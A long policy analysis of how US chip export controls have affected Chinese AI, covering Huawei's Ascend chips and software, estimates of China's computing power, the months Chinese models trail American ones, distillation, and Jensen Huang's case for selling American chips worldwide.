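DeepSeek has done much of this work. In September 2026 it released Ascend versions of its code for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. It also added Ascend support to TileLang, a language that lets programmers describe operations on blocks of data and leave more of the chip-specific detail to a compiler. Huawei has also made the 950 easier to program by adding hardware support for CUDA's style of parallel programming.

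Software that runs on a chip may still leave most of the chip's capacity unused. Epoch AI cites a test on identical GB300 hardware in which one inference program produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip and another produced 9,228. Nvidia users can choose the faster program, but users of Huawei's Ascend chips often have to wait for someone to adapt it. Chu (2026) concedes in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, a report in the state-run Global Times, that developers tuned most inference software to CUDA for years and left Huawei to catch up by itself. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that Huawei has since contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM, a popular open-source inference program.

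Analysts disagree about how mature CANN is. Epoch AI called Chinese chip software "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable" in an earlier article, and its study of Huawei's roadmap still puts CANN years behind CUDA. Shan and Patel, who examined code from DeepSeek, consider Huawei's ecosystem already mature. But DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good at programming chips directly, and a company without such engineers would probably find the software closer to Epoch AI's description.

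### Running models on Huawei's chips

Inference is easier than training to move to Huawei's chips. The developer has to adapt only one finished model, can compare its answers with those from an Nvidia chip, and can shift customers over gradually. If a server fails, another can take over. Inference also depends heavily on memory bandwidth, where Huawei is less far behind. Cunningham estimates that three to five Ascend chips match one Blackwell.

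The best evidence so far came on 1 December 2026, when DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash, the smaller of its current models, on the Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial live traffic. Over a two-hour period, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second.

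The response time is for requests averaging 98,440 tokens, 97.2% of which the system had already processed and stored, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). That left about 2,800 new tokens per request. Each chip processes 26,030 new tokens a second, so it would need about a tenth of a second for those, compared with nearly four seconds for the full request. Services in which a model works through a long task normally reuse stored text, and this would help an Nvidia chip as well.

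DeepSeek also says each chip earns 118 yuan (about $18) an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a $20,000 chip would earn back its price in about 47 days of continuous use, before the costs of servers, power and staff. Even if actual revenue is several times lower, Ascends look commercially useful for inference. DeepSeek has not disclosed what share of its traffic they carry, and it has kept support for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the same code.

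### Training models on Huawei's chips

Training a large model demands more of the chips. Thousands of them have to exchange results continuously for weeks, so one slow or faulty machine can hold up all the others. Small numerical errors can build up until the model stops improving, and engineers may have to return to an earlier saved version. Training also depends more on arithmetic speed, where the Ascend is weakest. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does the training work of eight to ten Ascends.

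DeepSeek has experienced these problems. When it tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends, Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Other Chinese developers have since had more success:

| Model | Developer | Work done on Chinese chips | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | DeepSeek | Training, abandoned | Ascend, number unknown |
| V4-Pro | A team in Shenzhen, with Huawei | Post-training only | 1,000 Ascend 910C |
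| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan, a delivery company | All training | More than 50,000, type undisclosed |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | All training | 8,192 Ascend 910C |

The Shenzhen team further trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro, adjusting all 1.6 trillion parameters. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributes this claim to the Shenzhen government. 金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026) reports that the chips reached more than 30% of their peak speed, not far below the 35% that V3's training hours imply for DeepSeek's Nvidia cluster. But post-training is a small part of the total work, and a run on 1,000 chips avoids many of the failures common in larger clusters.

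LongCat-2.0 is stronger evidence. It uses about 48 billion parameters per token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens:

6 × 48 × 10^9 × 35 × 10^12 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

That is about as much computation as V4-Pro's pre-training. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out the 910C and 950. Cunningham thinks they were probably Huawei's 910B or something similar, and estimates that the run took about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on the whole cluster. Blackwell chips could have done the same work in roughly 130,000 chip-days. Meituan reports that it never had to go back to an earlier version, but outsiders can't check this, and the company has not disclosed how much time it lost to failures.

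China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, released in November 2026, is the clearest case of a developer switching fully from Nvidia's platform to Huawei's. The state-owned company trained the model from start to finish on Ascend chips using MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch. It has 285 billion parameters, about as many as DeepSeek's V4-Flash. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) reports that it came third on a Chinese coding benchmark, ten points ahead of a July version of V4-Flash. China Telecom also published a 32-page account of its methods, which should make it easier for others to do the same.

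*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, June 2026) found that a growing number of Chinese laboratories were trying domestic chips for the earlier stages of training. None of these models has yet matched the best American ones. Cunningham places LongCat's performance near that of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. LongCat's performance could reflect Meituan's data and methods as much as its chips.

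Training something more ambitious looks possible, but it would require tens of thousands of scarce chips for much of a year. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could repeat the main training run of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, while the same number of GB300s would need about five days. The main run may be only a fifth of the project's total computation.

DeepSeek's plans remain unclear. The people who described its Inner Mongolian data centre to Bloomberg in September said the company would use those chips only for inference. Other reports say it will train V5 on Ascend 950s in 2027. The chips for V5 may come from a separate order, or DeepSeek may have changed its plans. Shan and Patel expect the company to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2027 or 2028.

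### Did the restrictions cause the switch?

China wanted its own chips long before October 2022. The government set up a national investment fund for chipmakers in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese work on such chips began years before the AI boom. Huawei would probably be selling Ascend chips today even if Washington had never restricted Nvidia's exports.

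凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) traces the Chinese industry's concern about its suppliers to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. China's self-sufficiency policy predates even the listing, but many companies first saw in 2019 how suddenly they could lose a supplier.

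Chinese government policy did little by itself to move AI developers off CUDA. Nvidia still had 55% of the Chinese market in 2025, more than a decade after the investment fund began. Developers took Huawei's Ascend chips more seriously once they could not count on getting Nvidia's. Kok and colleagues describe home-grown chips as a back-up plan that the latest restrictions have turned into a priority. The American restrictions are not the only cause, because Beijing has also obstructed Nvidia purchases since August 2025. For Blackwell chips, though, the American ban is the main obstacle.

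Chinese companies' continued interest in Nvidia cards suggests that most have not switched platforms by choice. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) cites a November 2026 Reuters report that they were interested in more than six million Nvidia graphics cards worth nearly $70 billion. These are not firm orders, and the cards are weaker than Nvidia's best chips. But the cards run CUDA, and the companies were interested in four times as many as Huawei's yearly output.

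Castellano argues that the restrictions give Huawei and Cambricon a captive market that subsidies could not have created. The ban on selling Blackwells does send customers to Huawei, but other American controls, on lithography machines and HBM, stop it from making enough chips to serve them. Huawei already has a waiting list, so more customers can't raise its output much in the short term.

Chinese developers can help improve Huawei's CANN software much sooner than its chips. Every laboratory that moves a model to Ascend finds faults in CANN for Huawei to fix, and those that publish their code spare others the same work. These improvements would remain even if Nvidia's best chips returned to China. Developers might well go back to Nvidia for training, but they would have working Ascend code and could leave Nvidia again with much less work.

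## How far the restrictions have slowed Chinese AI

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly four to eight months. The restrictions explain part of both gaps, but nobody can measure how much, because American companies also spend far more and Chinese developers have learned from American models. A rough calculation suggests that if the restrictions have halved China's computing power, they have set its models back by three or four months.

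### China's total computing power

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is the most detailed public count of China's AI chips. It adds up the chips from every source ChinaTalk could find, mostly to the end of 2025, and converts them to H100 equivalents by comparing their speed on 8-bit numbers.

| Source of chips | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
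| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Designed by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The ranges for smuggled and rented chips are wide because ChinaTalk had to simulate both. It drew random values for each unknown, such as the size of a cluster in Malaysia, repeated this many times and recorded the spread of the totals. A single news story can change the results considerably. When prosecutors accused Super Micro employees of smuggling, the estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

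A second ChinaTalk article estimated how many chips Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two writers did not share their numbers until they had finished. But the second writer admits that the demand estimate involves a lot of guesswork and that both totals could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

Excluding rentals, ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside China, or 9% of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world. Including rentals raises the share to 14%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents. If those are a third of the chips inside China, the total is about 2 million, close to ChinaTalk's figure. The two figures are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI.

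The United States acquired 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and 78% of the power added in the first half of 2026, according to an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis summarised by the Taiwanese site yam News. China has about 10%, so the American total is roughly seven times as large. Epoch AI separately estimates that Google alone has about 5 million H100 equivalents, nearly twice ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese companies.

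### Why published figures disagree

Estimates of the American share of the world's computing power depend on whether chips are counted by designer or by owner. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, counts by designer and puts the share at 96% at the end of 2025, with 67% for Nvidia, 18% for Google and 11% for Amazon. An Nvidia chip in Shanghai is therefore part of the American share. When Epoch AI counted by owner, the five largest American cloud companies had 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

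That ownership data covers chips from only five designers, and Huawei is the only Chinese one. ChinaTalk also counted chips from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller companies. These chips add up to about 200,000 H100 equivalents, or 7% of ChinaTalk's Chinese total.

Counting chips instead of computing power makes China look stronger. According to the October analysis, China has 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. Epoch AI attributes this to China's reliance on weaker chips and to the export rules.

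Converting chips to H100 equivalents can also be misleading. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s and counts them as only 224,000 H100s, but they have as much memory bandwidth as about 1.8 million H100s. A total weighted towards inference would therefore count the H20s eight times as heavily, although it would also change the figures for every other chip.

According to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. One petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations a second, or about one H100 working on 16-bit numbers. The official figure therefore equals about 1.6 million H100s if the government used 16-bit speeds, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million inside China, but only half as many if it used 8-bit speeds.

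Estimates also go out of date quickly. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The journalist Amanda Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that some 60 very large sites had 12 million H100 equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of the world's total. Only three of those sites are in China. The 27% figure implies a world total of about 44 million, more than twice the 20 million at the end of 2025. Dividing an old Chinese figure by a new world total would therefore make China's share look much too small.

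Chip counts also overstate the computing power China can use, because they include chips that sit idle or cannot work together. In 2023 many Chinese companies and local governments bought chips without knowing how to run them. ChinaTalk, summarising two Chinese investigations, reports that AI data centres supplied 1.7 billion chip-hours in the first half of 2024 but customers used only about a third. An Alibaba researcher described "fake" clusters of 10,000 chips that were spread over several cities and could not work together on one model. Idle capacity is probably a smaller problem now, since the price of a server with H200s roughly tripled in the year to October 2026.

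Smuggling can distort the figures for two countries, because sales records may still count a chip as being in Malaysia after it has moved on to China. Nanos and colleagues say they consistently find more chips leaving the countries that make them than data centres outside China report installing.

Chinese supercomputer owners have also become more secretive. In 2022, China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that export controls gave owners, especially those with smuggled chips, a further reason to avoid attention. But its database gained more Chinese systems again in 2024, so researchers can still find some.

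Rented chips are the largest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible range between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. The upper bound starts from the 16 million that American cloud companies hold and subtracts what American laboratories rent. Nobody has shown that Chinese companies rent close to 9 million, but the cloud companies don't publish figures that would rule it out.

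### Is 3.3 million a good estimate for the end of 2026?

If the 1 million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad are 30% of their total, that total is about 3.3 million. But the two numbers come from different organisations, and small changes in either matter. A 25% share would make the total 4 million, and a 35% share would make it 2.9 million. Even if 30% is exactly right, ChinaTalk's range of 600,000 to 1.8 million rented chips gives a total of 2 million to 6 million.

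Adding up the chips suggests that 3.3 million is too low. China had about 1.8 million H100 equivalents at home at the end of 2025, and Huawei's estimated output for 2026 adds nearly 900,000. Other Chinese designers, licensed H200s and another year of smuggling would probably bring the domestic total above 3 million. With 1 million rented abroad, Chinese companies would have more than 4 million, less than a quarter of them rented.

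China's computing power is growing, but even 4 million would be a smaller share of the world total than China had a year earlier. If the world total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would reach about 66 million at the end of 2026, and 4 million would be 6% of that.

### How many months Chinese models trail

Researchers usually express the gap between American and Chinese models as the number of months since an American model first reached the level of the best current Chinese model.

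| Comparison | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | An index combining many benchmarks |
| Epoch AI, open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months on average | The same index |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | Nine benchmarks, two of them not public |
| DeepSeek's own results for V4-Pro | 2 months | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek |

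Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American. DeepSeek's V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored 146.8, so DeepSeek was at least seven and a half months behind. Three other leading Chinese models from the second half of 2025 also scored about 145, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November.

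The estimated lag can change with the method used to convert a score gap into months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that matching a Chinese model with the nearest American model above it understates the gap, while matching it with the nearest one below overstates it. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth trend to the scores. Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year since September 2024. V3.2 was 9.4 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, or about eight months on that trend. The uncertainty in V3.2's score, around 3 points either way, could lengthen or shorten that estimate by two or three months.

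The 2026 figure is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which include the leading Chinese ones, trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points and four months. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be about seven months. Either American models improved much faster in early 2026 or the two methods of counting months give different results. The comparison also isn't strictly between countries, since American companies publish open-weight models too.

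The American government's estimate comes from CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It gives model *i* an ability θ and task *j* a difficulty δ, then finds the values that best fit the results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

CAISI scores AI models on a scale where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. V4-Pro was closest to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

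The choice of tests explains why DeepSeek's results suggest a gap of only two months. On three mathematics competitions, V4-Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, too close to the maximum to show much difference. But on a private programming test, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On abstract puzzles that are mostly secret, they scored 46% and 79%. Developers can't easily train for tests they haven't seen. CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, so it matters that it chose its benchmarks before it knew the results.

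The gap is even wider in some skills. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3, for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* reports that K3 scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting software flaws, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20.

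The Stanford AI Index for 2026 gives a very different impression, with a gap of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026). This percentage can't be converted into a lag in months without knowing how fast scores on the measure rise. Gaining a few points near the top of a test may take as long as gaining the previous thirty.

### What a benchmark gap leaves out

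Benchmarks measure what a finished model can do, which is only indirect evidence of what its developer could train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a more direct measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before its developer teaches it to solve problems or follow instructions. OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's in December. If DeepSeek and Moonshot published losses on comparable text, outsiders could see whether Chinese laboratories lag more in the expensive first stage of training or in the later ones.

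Even with an excellent model, a company may have too few chips to offer it to everyone who wants it. The price of V4-Pro doesn't suggest such a shortage, but it doesn't rule one out either. CAISI found that V4-Pro cost less to use than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, but a low price can reflect an efficient design or a company's willingness to accept thin profits.

The popularity of Chinese models is also a poor measure of China's computing capacity. An article in Lawfare, which publishes legal and security analysis, cites the narrowing gap between Chinese and American models as evidence that the chip controls failed. It points out that Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. This is good evidence that developers like the models,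 but weak evidence of how much computing power China has, because anyone can run an open-weight model, including American cloud companies with plenty of Nvidia chips. The figures also omit developers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The evidence on whether the gap is narrowing is mixed. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap for V4-Pro is slightly above Epoch AI's average of seven months since 2023, while the four-month gap for open-weight models in early 2026 is below it. Chinese developers have kept up with rapid progress, an achievement under the restrictions, but neither series shows them steadily catching up.

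### Separating the restrictions from other causes

Measuring the effect properly would require comparing China today with an otherwise identical China that had been free to buy any chip since October 2022. Comparing China before and after that date would not isolate the effect, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two months after the first rule. The launch set off an investment boom in the United States that would have opened a gap in computing power with China even without export controls.

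Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* puts American technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure since 2022 at more than $865 billion and Chinese companies' at about $67 billion, a ratio of 13 to 1. The Chinese figure is probably too low, because state telecom operators and local governments build many of the data centres. According to ChinaTalk's summary, these operators and governments planned or announced about 112 billion yuan of investment in 2024, while Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were on course to spend 130 billion. Doubling the Chinese total to allow for this still leaves a ratio of more than 6 to 1.

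China's lower spending is partly a result of the restrictions, so it can't independently explain why China has fewer chips, even though the spending ratio is close to the ratio in computing power. A company that can't buy Blackwell chips may hold its money back, and Chinese companies would probably have invested more if they could have bought the best hardware.

Stockpiles of fast chips delayed the effect of the restrictions. In the year before the October 2023 rule, Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s and 121,000 A800s, a Chinese-market version of the older A100. Models released in 2024 and early 2025 are therefore weak evidence of the effect of the rules now in force.

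Beijing's own limits on H20 and H200 purchases also caused some of the recent chip shortage. That part of the shortage is an effect of American policy only if Beijing would have allowed the purchases had the United States never imposed controls.

Energy and talent are weaker explanations for the gap. China has plenty of electricity, so its companies could probably have powered far more chips than they could buy. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus has only 7% of the computing power of the largest American site, and the limited supply of good chips helps explain the difference. Chinese organisations employ more than a third of the top researchers, so a lack of talent is unlikely to be the main cause.

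### Learning from American models

Distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers, has helped Chinese developers keep the gap small. The weaker model learns from those answers how to break down a problem, which it might otherwise have to discover through millions of failed attempts.

This takes very little computing power. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each come to 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. At $4.50 per million tokens, the price CAISI lists for the output of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the answers would cost $45,000. Answers from a more capable model might cost ten times as much and still be cheap.

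Distillation makes the effect of the restrictions harder to measure. If Chinese companies have used answers from American models to replace work that needed chips, the gap between models understates how much the chip shortage held them back. A developer that copies a rival's skills still has to wait for the rival to develop them. Distillation may also work less well for skills that the American company refuses to demonstrate, such as attacking software, though nobody has shown that this explains K3's low score.

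The Business Times reports that safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic threaten Chinese developers' cost advantage. In November 2026, with its delayed flagship still unfinished, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If so, the design could help Z.AI compensate for limited access to both chips and the outputs of US models.

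According to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, Washington was tightening access to chips in the same month that American laboratories were cracking down on distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be very hard to tell which change was responsible. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months and names both causes.

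### What Chinese companies say and pay

DeepSeek's founder and Tencent's president have both called a chip shortage an obstacle, and Moonshot reportedly expects slower releases without foreign capacity. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Alibaba does not expect its cloud business to regain its previous growth rate until 2028.

The companies know their own chip supply, but they have reasons to overstate a shortage. A shortage excuses a late model and strengthens a company's case when it asks Beijing for permission to import H200s. Alibaba's forecast is more believable because it was bad news for its shareholders.

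Prices are better evidence, and they suggest that the severity of the shortage has varied. In 2023, a planner at a large Chinese technology company said it had paid one and a half to two times Nvidia's official prices for restricted and China-specific chips. By September 2024, renting Nvidia chips was cheaper in China than in the United States. Many companies had given up training their own models by then, and few people were using AI services heavily. Some chips were idle, so the restrictions can't have been holding back every Chinese developer at that time, though the idle chips were often in small or badly run data centres. The high prices of 2026 point to a much more general shortage.

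### Studies of earlier and current controls

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, come closest to a proper comparison, though they study an older policy. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The government had proposed a list of 77 product categories but removed 18 after a review. The economists compared Chinese firms that had imported restricted products with firms that had imported only the removed ones:

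effect = change at affected firms − change at comparison firms

This subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as China's rapid growth. Affected firms cut imports of the restricted goods from the United States by about 90%. They raised research spending by 49% and filed 41% more patent applications. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their related patent applications.

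The study supports the critics' argument that export controls encourage innovation in the country they target. The argument fits Huawei better than DeepSeek, because Huawei supplies a replacement for the restricted product. But patents and spending measure effort, and firms may have worked harder yet produced something worse than they could previously import. AI chips are also a special case because an AI laboratory needs them to test its ideas, whereas a factory can design a new pump without the imported one.

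The evidence on the current restrictions is only correlational. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) examined how often GitHub programmers "forked" projects related to language models, meaning they copied the code to work on their own version. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly limited computing power. After 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards compressing models and running them more efficiently.

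This fits the idea that scarcity pushed developers towards efficient and freely available models. But China's government had promoted open-source software since at least 2015, and the success of DeepSeek's open models gave other companies a commercial reason to copy its approach. Jin and colleagues describe an association and don't claim that the controls caused the change.

### Do better algorithms make the restrictions matter less?

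Epoch AI's data suggests that a good model can be trained with relatively little computing power. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10^24 operations and xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10^26, about 120 times as many. Grok 4, released four months earlier, scored only 2.4 points higher. Moonshot may have benefited from other companies' work, and the figure for Grok 4 is speculative, but the gap would still be large if that figure were several times too high.

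Kaplan similarly reports that most of the Claude models the American company Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He adds that public estimates of their training computation have usually been too high. A run of 10^26 operations is about ten times the size of DeepSeek's pre-training run for V4-Pro and would take 50,000 H100s about two months at 40% of their peak speed. That is difficult for a Chinese start-up but feasible for a large company that can collect enough good chips in one place.

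One such run would take only about a day if all 2.8 million of China's H100 equivalents could work on it together. National computing power matters mostly because companies also need chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers, and because many companies are competing for the same chips.

This is why Kaplan can credit better algorithms with most recent progress and still call computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Laboratories need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the restrictions could slow Chinese work on algorithms even when developers have enough chips for a final training run. A method that Anthropic keeps secret also adds to the American lead, unlike a published one.

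A simple model shows how these effects combine. Suppose that a model's ability depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training method, and that both countries have equally good methods. The gap is then the time that the leader's advantage in computing power takes to disappear through growth:

gap in years = ln(US computing power ÷ Chinese computing power) ÷ ln(yearly growth in computing power × yearly growth in efficiency)

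With a ratio of 7 and computing power growing 3.3 times a year, the results are:

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Gap now | Gap if China had twice the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 13 months |
| 3 times | 10 months | 7 months |
| 6 times | 8 months | 5 months |

Faster algorithmic progress shortens the gap in months, because the whole field reaches any given level of capability sooner. With algorithmic efficiency improving three- to sixfold a year, the predicted gap is 8 to 10 months, which is near or a little above the measured one. If the restrictions have halved the computing power China would otherwise have, they account for three or four months of the gap.

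The model leaves out distillation, secret methods and how each country divides its chips between training models and serving customers, so its match with the measured gap could be a coincidence. The assumption that China lost half its computing power is only an illustration. The formula also implies that the gap should grow if China's share of the world's computing power keeps falling. If the American lead in chips doubled from 7:1 to 14:1, Chinese models would, by the same formula, fall another three or four months behind.

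## The case for keeping the world on American AI technology

Jensen Huang argues that the United States gains more from having the whole world, including China, build AI on American technology than it loses by selling chips to a rival. The argument is fairly strong for countries such as Brazil or the United Arab Emirates. It is much weaker for China, because each Nvidia chip sold there now adds to Chinese labs' computing power without taking a sale from Huawei, and because the Chinese government doesn't want to depend on American chips.

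People who make this argument often talk about the "American tech stack", meaning the US-made chips, programming software, cloud services and models that AI developers build on.

### The argument, step by step

Huang gave the fullest prepared version to investors on Nvidia's earnings call of May 2025, and he has since defended it in interviews and before Congress. It has five premises:

1. Many of the world's AI developers are in China.
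2. Developers write software for the chips they can get.
3. Their software and open-weight models spread abroad and bring customers to the chips they run best on.
4. The country that owns the dominant platform gains income, influence and security.
5. These gains are worth more than the computing power that chip sales give to Chinese labs.

"The platform that wins the AI developers wins AI," Huang told the investors. He said China already had the computing power to train advanced models, so a ban would cost American companies a $50 billion market without keeping AI out of China. He counted DeepSeek's models and Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, as American successes if they ran best on American hardware, because their users would then help improve it. He also expected the platform to eventually include 6G mobile networks and quantum computing, which would make losing it more damaging.

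In December 2026, Huang focused more on Huawei. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said in prepared remarks for House lawmakers, quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He warned that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market in which to build its scale, technology and standards. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he accepted some limits for national security but wanted American companies to compete within them.

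Huang's written testimony to the Senate two days later was more cautious. He told the senators that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, and that open models help researchers examine and improve AI. He acknowledged a debate about China but did not ask for permission to sell there.

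### How a network effect works

A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each user as other people adopt it, as telephones do. With AI chips the effect is indirect, because owners benefit from the software developers write for the chips, not directly from other people's chips. In his spring 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said that developers most need "an install base", and that several hundred million Nvidia GPUs were in use.

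Suppose a developer has written a program for Nvidia's chips, and 100 data-centre operators around the world would each pay $50,000 for it. At first, 10 of the operators use Huawei's chips instead. Then operators in China switch to Huawei's chips, raising the number to 30.

| Operators using Huawei | Sales of a Huawei version | Profit if adapting it costs $600,000 | Profit if adapting it costs $100,000 |
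|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.5 million | –$0.1 million | $0.4 million |
| 30 | $1.5 million | $0.9 million | $1.4 million |

If adapting a program to Huawei's chips costs $600,000, the developer won't do it for 10 operators, and the next buyer has one more reason to choose Nvidia. With 30 operators, a Huawei version is profitable and the buyer no longer has that reason. If this happened with thousands of programs, Nvidia could eventually lose customers in Brazil or India as a result of losing China.

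The argument depends heavily on how portable software is, as the last column shows. If adapting the program costs only $100,000, the developer supports both chips from the start, and Nvidia's larger installed base gives it no advantage.

The same effect applies to Chinese developers. A developer who starts on Huawei's chips could spend $600,000 on an Nvidia version and reach another 70 operators, which would bring in $3.5 million. As long as most of the world uses Nvidia, Chinese developers who want foreign customers have a good reason to support it. DeepSeek kept support for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the code it adapted for Huawei's. For Huang's fears to come true, Huawei would have to win many customers outside China as well as inside it.

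### The comparison with the dollar

Huang often compares the American stack to the dollar. In August 2025 he told Yahoo Finance that he wanted the stack to be the foundation for the world's technology, as the dollar is for the world's economies, "and that includes China", according to TMTPOST's *Nvidia’s Huang Says U.S. Tech Stack Should Be Global Standard* (2025). In another interview, quoted by Wccftech, he made the comparison alongside his claim about half of the world's developers and said that the first job of any platform is "to win all developers".

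The comparison between American AI technology and the dollar is partly right. Companies use the dollar largely because other companies do, which makes it hard to replace. The dollar's wide use also gives the United States power, since foreign banks that need dollars have to respect American sanctions.

The network effect in AI chips is probably weaker than the dollar's, because it depends on the cost of adapting software. A Brazilian exporter and an Indian importer have to agree on a currency, but they don't have to use the same AI chips. A user sends a model text and gets text back, whatever hardware the model runs on.

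The dollar is also a poor argument for selling chips to everyone. It has remained dominant even though Washington shuts sanctioned banks out of the dollar system, and Washington has power over those banks because it can exclude them. Huang could reply that heavy use of sanctions pushes other countries to look for alternatives, which is the stronger part of the comparison. Exclusion also works faster with money than with chips, since a bank can lose access to dollar payments in days, while a chip keeps working for years after its maker leaves the market.

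China's use of the dollar doesn't fit Huang's picture very well either. Chinese companies use dollars in foreign trade, but China runs its domestic economy on the yuan, limits the flow of money across its borders, and launched its own international payment system in 2015. Beijing seems to want a similar arrangement for chips, using some American chips where they are most useful and Chinese chips for as much of the rest as possible.

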